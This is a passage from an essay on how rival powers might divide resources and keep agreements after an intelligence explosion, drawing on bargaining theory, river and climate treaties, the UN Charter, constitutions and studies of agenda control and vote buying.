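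It would be better to reserve a share for claimants like these in advance, as Forethought's draft treaty does by setting aside 10 percent for cooperating countries. A similar reserve here would hold 900 units and leave 2,700 for each of the three founders. Somebody would still have to decide who qualified, but the founders would have less reason to keep newcomers out because they would have no claim to the reserved units.

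The comparison is too favorable to fixed shares in one respect, because it only involves dividing things up. Being entitled to a third of the resources doesn't help countries decide whether people may make copies of a digital mind, or whether to release an AI model that can design new viruses. Questions like these are the best reason to have a procedure, since the countries will have to answer them jointly.

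### When one party pulls ahead

If A becomes able to seize everything, B and C have either a legal right to 3,000 units each or two votes against one. Neither would help them much if A ignored it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides can see an agreement that would benefit both, but at least one can't credibly promise to keep it.

The idea comes from research on why countries fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, pointed out that war is destructive and risky, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute 100 units of territory. The stronger one has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. The stronger country can expect 72 units from a war and the weaker one 18. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger country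 between 72 and 82 units is better for both than war.

Fearon's main explanations for why states might fight anyway are that they have private information, which they have reason to misrepresent, and that they can't always commit to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts of power cause several different versions of the commitment problem.

In a simple example, two rival countries, X and Y, have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. If X attacks now, it has an 80 percent chance of winning both years' resources, less the tenth that the war destroys, so it can expect 144 units. By next year Y will have much better AI, and X's chance of winning will drop to 10 percent.

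Y would like to prevent a war by making concessions to X. It can hand over all 100 units this year, but that isn't enough, so it must also promise something for next year. By then X could expect only 9 units from a war, and Y would have no reason to give it more. X can therefore count on at most 109 units from peace, so it attacks.

A division of 150 units for X and 50 for Y would have left both better off than war, from which Y can expect only 36. But Y would have to hand over at least 50 units next year, when it could get away with handing over only 9. When the shift in power is this big, Powell writes, the side that used to be weak "is certain to want to renege." If X's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, X could count on up to 154 units from peace, and the two could reach a deal.

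A procedure would not have helped. Suppose Y had promised to let a joint court divide next year's resources, and both sides expected the court to award X 50 units. Y would be no more willing to obey the court than to hand over the 50 units directly. In both cases, X attacks while it still can, before anyone has broken a promise.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of a pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that large, rapid shifts in economic power have been exceedingly rare, so there is little evidence on how well Fearon's argument predicts what governments do in response to them. An intelligence explosion might cause such a shift, which would make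 the argument matter more than it has for most past wars.

The two kinds of commitment still differ after power has shifted. Suppose A would tolerate giving up 1,000 units but would break the treaty before giving up 6,000. A commitment to a fixed share would then collapse, whereas B and C could vote to accept 500 units each. The joint body might survive for years this way. But B and C would be getting roughly what they could have bargained for without a treaty, so the procedure's survival would not mean that it was protecting them.

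Voting can also make the leader more likely to break the agreement, because the leader doesn't know what the others will decide. Moorhouse's two-power model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the leader can keep its promised 5,000 units or try to seize all 10,000, and will end up with 1 unit if the attempt fails. With the strong risk aversion Moorhouse assumes, it will keep its promise if the attempt has at least about an 8 percent chance of failing. If it expected a vote to leave it with only 1,000 units, the chance of failure would have to be at least 25 percent for it to keep the agreement.

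These figures suggest that enforcement doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect, which is encouraging. But they depend heavily on the leader's attitude to risk. With the milder risk aversion of Moorhouse's square-root example, the chance of failure needed to protect an even split rises from 8 percent to 30 percent, and for a leader that values every unit equally, it rises to 50 percent.

### How to hold the leader to its word

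*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers several ways to keep that chance of failure high enough. One is balanced growth, in which the two sides expand in step so that neither gains a decisive advantage, and each responds to small violations before they add up. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future to pass up a quick gain. Moorhouse worries most that a country might secretly build the technology it needs to break away.

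Balanced growth could also be expensive. Powell shows that states may prefer a war to paying indefinitely for the forces they need to deter one. Two powers that had to match each other's defences across the solar system might eventually prefer war too.

How well a treaty survives a shift in power can also depend heavily on what the two sides share. Powell discusses disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory, where each concession makes the other side stronger in the next round. The same effect could protect the weaker side in a treaty. If the weaker side received half of the chips and data centres, it would keep some power to defend its share, whereas with half of each year's profits it would have to rely on the leader to go on paying.

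Another remedy is for each side to bind itself with AI. A government could let AI systems control its response to violations, and they would retaliate even when doing so no longer served its interests. Or it could install systems that would damage its own economy or armed forces if it broke the treaty. The other side would need to inspect these systems, and Moorhouse doubts that it could easily confirm what they would do.

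The two sides could also jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial army run by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. Each side would have an overwhelming reason to take control of a human army. Moorhouse thinks an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed it. That standard would be hard to meet, since the technology would be new and mostly untested when the two sides had to start relying on it. Moorhouse also recognises that leaders might find the idea too strange to accept.

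If such an enforcer could work, its job would be simpler under a fixed share, where it would mostly check that each side had its half. Under a joint body, it would have to carry out whatever the body decided, so a country that couldn't tamper with the enforcer could get the same result by winning over enough delegates.

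## What treaties, constitutions and contract experiments show about surprise

There is no direct evidence on whether procedural or substantive commitments would handle surprises better, because nobody has yet tried to divide the Sun's energy or build an army of AI enforcers. But governments have divided rivers, limited pollution and written constitutions, and many of these agreements later faced events their drafters hadn't planned for.

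### A river divided by volume

In 1922, negotiators from seven American states signed a compact that permanently divided the water of the Colorado River. The Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) got 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) got the same. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact* explains that the negotiators assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet, which seemed to leave some water for Mexico and for later growth.

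That assumption rested on only 20 years of measurements, according to TreeFlow's *The Compact and Lees Ferry*, and the flow from 1906 to 2004 averaged about 15.1 million acre-feet a year. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average for the last seven years at 10.3 million. In 1944 the US promised Mexico another 1.5 million, so commitments now total 16.5 million, 60 percent more than the recent flow.

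Although the drought was a surprise, the negotiators could have known that their estimate of the river's flow was too high. Eugene La Rue, a government hydrologist who had surveyed much of the river, calculated a flow of 15.0 million acre-feet a year and wrote to Herbert Hoover, who chaired the negotiations, but received only a thank-you note. As Eos points out, the higher figure made a deal easier because everyone seemed to get more water. A treaty that promised percentages would have removed much of the temptation to overestimate, since inflating the total doesn't increase anyone's percentage.

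The two basins' amounts are also less equal than they look. The Upper Basin states promised not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point, to drop below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. If this promise obliges them to deliver 7.5 million a year whatever the weather, the whole shortage falls on them. The table shows the result in millions of acre-feet, leaving out Mexico's water.

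| Average flow | Lower Basin | Upper Basin | Each basin, if the compact had promised halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 (assumed in 1922) | 7.5 | 7.5, with 1.4 to spare | 8.2 |
| 13.0 (roughly the 20-year average in 2022) | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 10.3 (the last seven years) | 7.5 | 2.8 | 5.15 |

The Upper Basin states can reply that climate change, not their own use, caused the flow to fall. A lot of water therefore depends on how a court would read the word "cause", even though the compact's numbers are very precise.

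Native American tribes also had no part in the talks, and the compact gave them no specific amounts of water, even though twenty-nine tribes have enforceable rights to as much as 2.8 million acre-feet a year.

None of this mattered much for decades because the Upper Basin used far less than its share. After a severe drought began in 2000, the states and the federal government added temporary rules without changing the compact. In 2023, for example, the Lower Basin states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with the federal government paying for 2.3 million of them.

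The main temporary rules for the Colorado River expire at the end of 2026, and the states have failed to agree on replacements. In June the federal government said it would impose a ten-year plan if they remained deadlocked (Myskow, 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). On 21 August it issued a framework for 2027 to 2036, with operating rules for only the first two years (Bureau of Reclamation, *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*). CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) had already criticised the plan for leaving states guessing every two years.

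Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27 percent of its supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet (Heath, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, 2026). Arizona joined Nevada's lawsuit in October (Heath, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*, 2026), and in November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

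The three Lower Basin states have since sent the federal government a draft agreement of their own. But on 4 December, Hager (2026) reported in *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* that California's farm and city water agencies still disagreed about cutbacks.

The Colorado is a good example of how fixed amounts fail, but one river can't show that percentages would have done better. The compact also supported decades of dam building and economic growth by establishing how much water each basin could count on. Courts and the federal government can impose a default outcome on the states, but two rival AI powers would have no such authority above them.

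### Percentages and commissions on other rivers

Larger samples give some support to dividing river water by percentage. In *Climate change, conflict, and cooperation*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of countries with river treaties between 1948 and 2001 and found more cooperation where the rule for dividing water was both specific and flexible.

In an earlier working paper of the same name, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2014) explain that they sorted the rules by specificity and flexibility. A fixed volume is specific but inflexible, while a duty to consult is flexible but doesn't specify how much water each country will get. A percentage is both specific and flexible. To measure cooperation, they scored each recorded event over water from −7 for war to +7 for a voluntary merger of the two countries, then averaged the scores of the events that followed each treaty.

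This matches the earlier comparison of three countries dividing resources, in which a fixed share worked better than a fixed amount or a vote when the total changed. However, the study uses a single long-run average for each of its 221 pairs of countries, so it can compare rivers with variable and steady rainfall but can't show whether a treaty helped a particular pair through a drought.

Joint institutions seem to help too. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, examined the signatories of 315 river agreements year by year, which gave 6,620 observations. They counted how many of four features each treaty had: monitoring, enforcement, a way to resolve disputes, and an international organisation with some authority. They estimated the chance that two signatories would begin a militarised dispute, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

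Treaties with one of these four features had a 23 percent lower chance of a dispute than treaties with none, and treaties with all four had a 71 percent lower chance. Severe water scarcity raised the chance by 40 percent compared with abundant water. On these estimates, two or three features could more than offset the effect of a severe shortage.

The evidence is less clear on whether institutions help *more* when water is scarce. In a second model, having all four features was associated with a 56 percent reduction under severe scarcity and a 37 percent reduction when water was abundant, but the interaction between institutions and scarcity was far from statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that institutions are associated with peace in general than that they help countries absorb shocks.

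The disputes also need not be about water, as Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2016) note in *Climate Change and Water Variability*. Tir and Stinnett count them anyway because quarrels over a river can damage relations generally. Friendly countries might also find it easier to set up commissions, which would make commissions look more effective than they are. Tir and Stinnett reply that water scarcity tends to produce stronger institutions, and that the link with peace remained when they modelled how countries form treaties.

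A later study, *Do treaties matter?* (Dinar, Katz and colleagues, 2019), is less encouraging. It looked at hostile events separately from friendly ones and found no support for the claim that treaties reduce conflict. It did find more cooperation between countries that had signed several agreements, possibly because later treaties fixed the faults of earlier ones. If so, being willing to renegotiate may matter as much as getting the first treaty right.

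### Kyoto's targets and Montreal's adjustments

Two environmental treaties show the difference between renegotiating quickly and slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set each industrialised country a fixed target for its greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, on average about 5 percent below 1990 levels. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also began with fixed targets, for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but included a quick way to tighten them.

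Judged by compliance, the Kyoto Protocol worked. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took part met their targets, nine of them with the help of credits bought from abroad. But the US never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew, and China, which had no target because it was a developing country, nearly tripled its carbon dioxide emissions between 1997 and 2012.

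New targets required an amendment, which three-quarters of the parties had to accept. In December 2012 the parties agreed on targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment only came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Within a year of the signing, scientists had much stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

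The parties could move quickly because the treaty lets them adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying anything. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made holding out less attractive.

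Perhaps ozone was simply the easier problem. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be affordable. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares each treaty's costs and benefits for the US. According to official estimates, complying with Montreal would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly from avoided skin cancer. Even acting alone, the US would have gained about $1.4 trillion. One estimate put Kyoto's costs to the US at $325 billion and its benefits at $12 billion.

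Given these incentives, Montreal would probably have done better than Kyoto even if the two had swapped procedures. Countries may also have accepted Montreal's strong procedure because they expected to lose little by it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes a procedure for revising climate targets, but each country chooses its own, so a majority cannot tighten another country's target.

A comparison within the Montreal Protocol avoids some of this difficulty. At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties tightened the limits on chemicals already in the treaty and added new chemicals. The tighter limits took effect for all parties in March 1991. The additions needed ratification, so they took effect only in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified them. The environmental problem and most of the negotiators were the same, so avoiding ratification seems to have saved well over a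 year. This is strong evidence about speed, but it doesn't show that the parties would have agreed to tighten any limits if doing so had been expensive.

### When the procedure itself is out of date

Montreal's procedure let a majority change the limits, but the United Nations Charter of 1945 made its central procedure almost impossible to change. It gives China, France, Russia, the UK and the US permanent seats on the Security Council, and each can veto any decision that isn't procedural. To amend the Charter, two-thirds of all members must approve and ratify the change, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any proposal to remove its veto.

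UN membership has grown from 51 countries to 193 since then, but the permanent members are still the main victors of the Second World War. India has no permanent seat, and neither does any country in Africa or Latin America. Members have amended the Charter only three times, and the latest amendment took effect in 1973. All three amendments changed the size of UN bodies or rules that depended on it, and none changed the permanent seats or the veto.

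The largest change shows that, even under this procedure, permanent members may ratify an amendment they did not vote for. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, in response to the many newly independent countries that had joined the UN. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the UK and the US abstained, but all four had ratified the change by August 1965. Permanent members were evidently willing to accept new seats without vetoes, and blocking them might have done a member political harm.

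Members have also changed how the Council works without amending the Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains. In 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat. The Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

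A procedure adapts well to questions the drafters left open, but its choice of who decides can become outdated, just as a fixed outcome such as a volume of water can. An AI treaty that gave permanent vetoes to the leading countries of 2026 could have the same problem within a few years.

The veto may still have done more good than harm. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whereas no permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN. Without a veto, the great powers might not have joined, or might have left after losing an important vote. We can't tell from one case whether a more flexible UN would have lasted, because we don't know which countries would have stayed.

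### What goes with long-lived constitutions

National constitutions provide a much larger sample. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected data on more than 900 of them, going back to 1789. They put the average lifespan at about 19 years. They also estimated how a constitution's design affects its risk of being replaced each year, allowing for shocks such as wars, coups and economic crises.

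Constitutions tended to last longer when more groups helped to write or approve them, when they were easier to amend, and when they were more detailed. The last finding is surprising, because many lawyers admire the short US Constitution and think a framework should leave the details to later generations.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton suggest that bargaining over details makes the parties reveal what they want and gives more groups a reason to defend the result. Detail also works well with easy amendment, since detailed provisions need updating. India has amended its constitution, one of the longest in the world, more than 100 times since 1950 but has never replaced it.

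On this evidence, drafters who expect surprises needn't keep an agreement vague. But a more detailed constitution can have a longer list of rights or longer rules for electing a parliament, so the finding doesn't favour substantive commitments over procedural ones. People who can agree on details may also be those who already get along.

The finding about amendments has a measurement problem. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton count a constitution as replaced when a new one is adopted without following the old one's amendment procedure. If that procedure is easy, a country can rewrite nearly everything and still be counted as having the same constitution. Hungary, for example, amended its communist constitution into a democratic one in 1989. Easy amendment may therefore preserve the document better than it preserves the original promises, so it offers little reassurance to a country that signed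 to secure one guarantee.

### How governments plan for surprise

Treaties often give governments some way out of their commitments. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling matters because scholars otherwise tend to study famous treaties, which may be unusual.

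Koremenos found that governments choose flexibility provisions to suit the problem. When they are very uncertain about how an agreement will affect them, they more often limit how long it lasts or add an escape clause that lets a party temporarily suspend its obligations. An escape clause helps with a temporary shock, such as a sudden rise in imports, after which the original terms make sense again. An expiry date is better when a government fears that the terms will become permanently unsuitable.

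The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Koremenos analysed in earlier work, used an expiry date in this way. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to give them up forever before seeing how the treaty worked. The treaty was therefore set to run for 25 years from 1970, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

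The sample shows what governments thought they needed when they signed, but not whether it helped later. The nuclear example also depended on members having time to watch the treaty work, which two AI powers might not have.

### Why flexible terms can cause resentment

These studies share the problem that the parties chose their own terms. An experiment can control the circumstances much better. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) reports one with students in Zurich. It tested Hart's idea that people judge what they receive against what their contract could have given them.

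In the experiment, buyers could buy a good that was worth 140 to them. The good had an 80 percent chance of costing the seller 20 to produce and a 20 percent chance of costing 80. Under a rigid contract, sellers competed in an auction to set a fixed price before anyone knew the cost. That price was too low to cover the high cost, so no trade took place when the cost was 80. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the final price once the cost was known, so trade was possible in both cases.

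Sellers could then deliver lower quality. This cost them 5 extra and reduced the good's value to the buyer by 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it. Under rigid contracts, sellers did it about 6 percent of the time. Under flexible contracts, they did it about 25 percent of the time when the cost was low, even though buyers paid them more, an average of about 51 instead of 41.

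Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's explanation is that a seller with a rigid contract could not hope for a higher price, whereas a seller with a flexible one knew the buyer could have paid more. A country might likewise accept a fixed third of some resource but resent getting a third from a vote that could have given it half. It might then retaliate in ways that are hard to punish, such as sending its weakest inspectors.

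The experiment doesn't show that rigid terms are better overall, because they also prevented worthwhile trades when the cost was high. Its flexible contract let one side set the price alone, which is closer to giving the strongest country sole control than to letting members vote, and people may resent a decision less if they had a say in it. The fixed price also seems to have felt fair because of the competition beforehand. If one power dictated the shares in a treaty, the others might resent them from the start.

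### Selection and speed

The experiment used students playing for modest sums, but it avoids a selection problem in the studies of real treaties, which can only include agreements that somebody signed. A treaty with strong voting rules may never appear in the data because a powerful country refused to join. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make the related point that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the governments would have done anyway. An agreement to share power after an intelligence explosion would require far more.

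The historical surprises were also slow. Almost 80 years passed between the signing of the Colorado compact and the start of the drought. Suppose events moved ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, while governments acted no faster than they do now. Montreal's tighter limits took eight months to come into force, and in that time the world would go through nearly seven years' worth of change at the old pace. The federal process for replacing the Colorado rules ran from June 2023 to August 2026, which would be long enough for more than 30 years' worth.

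At that speed, only terms that adjust without a meeting could keep up. A share set as a percentage adjusts when the total changes, and a limit can be set to tighten automatically when a measurement passes a threshold. But neither can respond to something nobody thought to measure. The members would still have to meet to deal with that, and the quickest procedure described here took most of a year to put into effect a decision everyone had already accepted.

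## How decision procedures are manipulated

When a joint body meets, its members will try to steer its decisions. They can work within the rules, for instance by arranging the order of votes, or they can buy votes, bring in new voters or rewrite the rules. Most of these methods have a known defence, but the defences have drawbacks.

### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose three equal blocs of countries must choose between a pause in frontier AI development, a licensing system for AI companies, and a joint international project. The cautious bloc wants a pause. Its second choice is licensing, because it thinks a joint project would speed AI up. The leading bloc wants licensing so that its companies can carry on, and it would rather join a project than stop. The third bloc, which has no AI companies, wants a joint project because it would own part of it. Its second choice is a pause, which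 would at least keep the leading bloc from getting further ahead.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Pause | Licences | Joint project |
| Leading | Licences | Joint project | Pause |
| No AI companies | Joint project | Pause | Licences |

Two of the three blocs prefer a pause to licences, two prefer licences to a joint project, and two prefer a joint project to a pause. So whichever policy the body adopts, a majority would prefer another. This is a voting cycle. The rankings follow a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*.

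Agenda control is the power to decide which options members vote on and in what order. For example, a body choosing among three policies might vote on two of them first, then vote between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Policy added in the second vote | Winner if blocs vote for what they prefer each time | Winner if blocs think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or licences | Joint project | Joint project | Licences |
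| Licences or joint project | Pause | Pause | Joint project |
| Joint project or pause | Licences | Licences | Pause |

Thinking ahead changes the results because a bloc may see that its favourite would win the first vote but lose the second. In the top row, the cautious bloc knows that a pause would lose the second vote to the joint project, its last choice. It does better by voting first for licences, which would beat the joint project. But in both columns each order produces a different winner, so a chair who knows how the blocs vote can get any of the three policies by choosing the order.

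Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that if every combination is equally likely, the proportion rises with the number of voters and options, but that even slight departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

Dividing resources is different because it always produces a cycle. Whatever the division, some pair of countries can do better by taking what the third one has. Suppose countries A, B and C each hold a third, each wants as much as possible, and C decides what they vote on. C first proposes to split everything equally with A and leave B with nothing, and A and C vote for it. C then proposes 1 percent for B and 99 percent for itself. B votes yes because 1 percent is better than nothing, so the proposal passes and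 A loses everything.

Suppose policies vary along at least two dimensions, such as how strict safety rules are and how widely countries share the profits, and each voter prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that a chain of majority votes then connects any policy to any other, unless some policy would lose to no other in a majority vote, which almost never happens. An agenda setter can therefore reach any result if they know everyone's preferences, control the agenda alone, and face voters who simply back the option they prefer in each vote.

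McKelvey (1979), *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this result to almost any continuous preferences. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

These conditions are hard to meet, though. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that if the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, voters can think ahead. Country A would then see where C's first proposal was leading and reject it. When voters' ideal policies lie close to a common centre, moving the group to an extreme policy also takes an impractically long series of votes, with outcomes often swinging back and forth. A chair would therefore find it harder to manipulate a vote on a safety standard among governments with similar views than a vote on who owns what.

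Voting on the status quo last, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires, would also limit C's gains. C's final proposal would then have to beat equal thirds directly. C would have to offer A or B more than a third to win their vote, so C could never get more than two-thirds. That is a large improvement on 99 percent, and the rule is easy to write into a treaty, but it helps whoever already benefits from the status quo.

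### Testing agenda control on a flying club

Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a decision at their large flying club, which was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they broke the decision into a sequence of smaller questions. The club chose the fleet they had been aiming for.

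Plott and Levine then ran laboratory experiments in which participants' pay depended on which option their group chose. The agenda usually led the group to the option the experimenters had planned. Plott and Levine concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can sometimes control the decision, though they didn't know how far this extends. Delegates to an AI convention would probably be harder to steer than members of a flying club, because they would have advisers and a better idea of what everyone else wanted.

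In a later experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that chairs arranged proposals in their own favour and that the other members hardly punished them for it. Chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did, which seems to have protected them from punishment.

A body could draw the order of votes at random instead of letting the chair set it. In the example with three blocs, each policy would then have a one-in-three chance of winning. Nobody could rig the result, but luck would decide whether the world paused AI development, and an urgent question might come last.

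### Making a single offer

An agenda setter can manipulate the outcome without a voting cycle if the others can only accept or reject one proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it. If they refuse, the budget reverts to a fallback level set by law.

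To put numbers on this, suppose the median voter would like to spend 100 and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is q, and q is below 100, the largest budget that can pass is

200 − q.

The official can get 120 if the fallback is 80, and 200 if the fallback is zero, which would close the schools. If the fallback is already 100 or more, no increase will pass. So the worse the fallback, the more the official gains from making the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, counterintuitively, that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because the schools then stay open even if the proposal is voted down.

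The same logic applies to Moorhouse's two powers. Suppose one can make a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. If refusal restarts the race at even odds, the other side will accept anything above 100 units, so the proposer keeps almost 9,900 of the 10,000. If refusal gives each side half, the proposer has to offer something at least as good. In MacAskill's convention, the US would probably write the first draft of the treaty and also do best if the talks failed, which is the worst combination for everyone else.

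The most direct defence is a better default, although the stronger side will be more tempted to ignore that default. Another defence is to let any member propose amendments, so that nobody has a monopoly on proposals. This helps unless the members end up with three or more options and a cycle among them.

### Voting for something other than what you want

The cautious bloc voted for licences although it preferred a pause, which economists call strategic voting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that almost no voting rule can prevent it.

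The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that accept every possible combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, meaning that the winner is that voter's favorite among the options that can win, whatever the others submit, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

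The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of manipulation with fifteen voters and four options. Under the Borda count, each voter gives 1 point to their last choice, 2 to the next, and so on up to 4. When everyone votes honestly, one option gets 52 points and another gets 51. If one voter who prefers the runner-up to the leader moves the runner-up to the top of their ballot and the leader to the bottom, the runner-up wins 52 to 51.

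The theorem guarantees only that such opportunities exist, not that they are common or that anyone will notice them. A strategic voter needs to know roughly how the others will vote and work out which ballot to submit. Under some voting rules, this calculation is very hard when there are many voters and options. That difficulty would not protect a treaty body with nine members and a handful of options, and AI advisers could also help a government guess how the others would vote.

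It also doesn't apply to voting rules that use chance, or to choices between only two options, as Endriss (2020) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*. With two options, voters can never gain by voting for the option they like less. But if members vote only yes or no, whoever writes the question has the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe.

The most useful exception is for "single-peaked" preferences, where the options can go in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. Suppose three countries are deciding how long AI companies must wait before using a new model to improve the next one. They would like 30, 60 and 180 days, so a rule that takes the median gives 60. The country that wants 180 days would gain nothing by asking for 1,000, nor would the country that wants 30 by asking for zero, because the median would still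 be 60.

Taking the average works much worse. Honest answers would average 90 days, but the third country could get the 180 days it wants by asking for 450.

Majority voting also avoids cycles when preferences are single-peaked, because the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. Dasgupta and Maskin list six properties, including resistance to strategic voting and equal treatment of voters and of options, and show that wherever any voting rule can satisfy all six, majority rule is the only one that does.

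A treaty body could protect itself from manipulation by voting on one number at a time. This might still fail if a government's support doesn't fall steadily as the number moves away from its favorite. For example, a government could reasonably prefer either no wait or a wait long enough to make AI safer, and like a short wait least. Bundling the issues, as MacAskill proposes, makes it easier to compensate the losers, but the more issues a vote combines, the less likely it is that preferences will fit on a single scale.

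### Paying for votes

Governments can also pay others to vote their way. Ten of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that when a developing country took one of these seats, its American aid rose by 59 percent on average, or about $16 million a year for a typical country, and its UN aid rose by 8 percent, or about $1 million. In years with major diplomatic events, the increases were $45 million and $8 million.

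American aid jumped in the year a country won its seat on the Council, stayed high during the term, and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. This timing counts against the explanations that a seat draws attention to a country's needs or that the country is becoming more important in general. A country's needs don't disappear when it leaves the Council. The extra UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, which has had an American head since 1947.

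Kuziemko and Werker couldn't test whether the aid changed any votes. Nobody knows how a country would have voted without it, and governments rarely put a resolution to a vote unless they expect it to pass. The resolution to authorise the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote.

Still, these amounts are small compared with what an AI treaty might divide. A rotating member of the Council has no veto and little formal power, yet its vote seems to have been worth tens of millions of dollars in an important year. A vote that could decide who owns a large part of the solar system's resources would be worth far more, and the richest AI power could easily pay for it.

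### Recruiting members

The International Whaling Commission is a good place to look for vote buying because its members have argued about the same question for decades. Any country, even a landlocked one, can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote.

Opponents of whaling were the first to take advantage of this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*, the commission grew from 17 members to almost 40 between 1978 and 1982, as governments manoeuvred before a vote on banning commercial whaling. New members included Austria and Switzerland, which are landlocked. The ban required three-quarters of the votes cast and passed 25 to 7, one vote more than the minimum.

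Japan, which wanted to lift the ban, then did the same. One of its officials told the Monitor in 2000 that Japan could either bring in new countries or persuade existing opponents, and agreed that persuading them was very difficult. Membership rose from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and landlocked Mongolia and Mali joined on Japan's side. The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* described this as a ten-year campaign to recruit small countries with large aid packages.

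Japan has always denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), a Japanese official pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But St Vincent received about fifty times as much per person, because India had roughly 10,000 times as many people.

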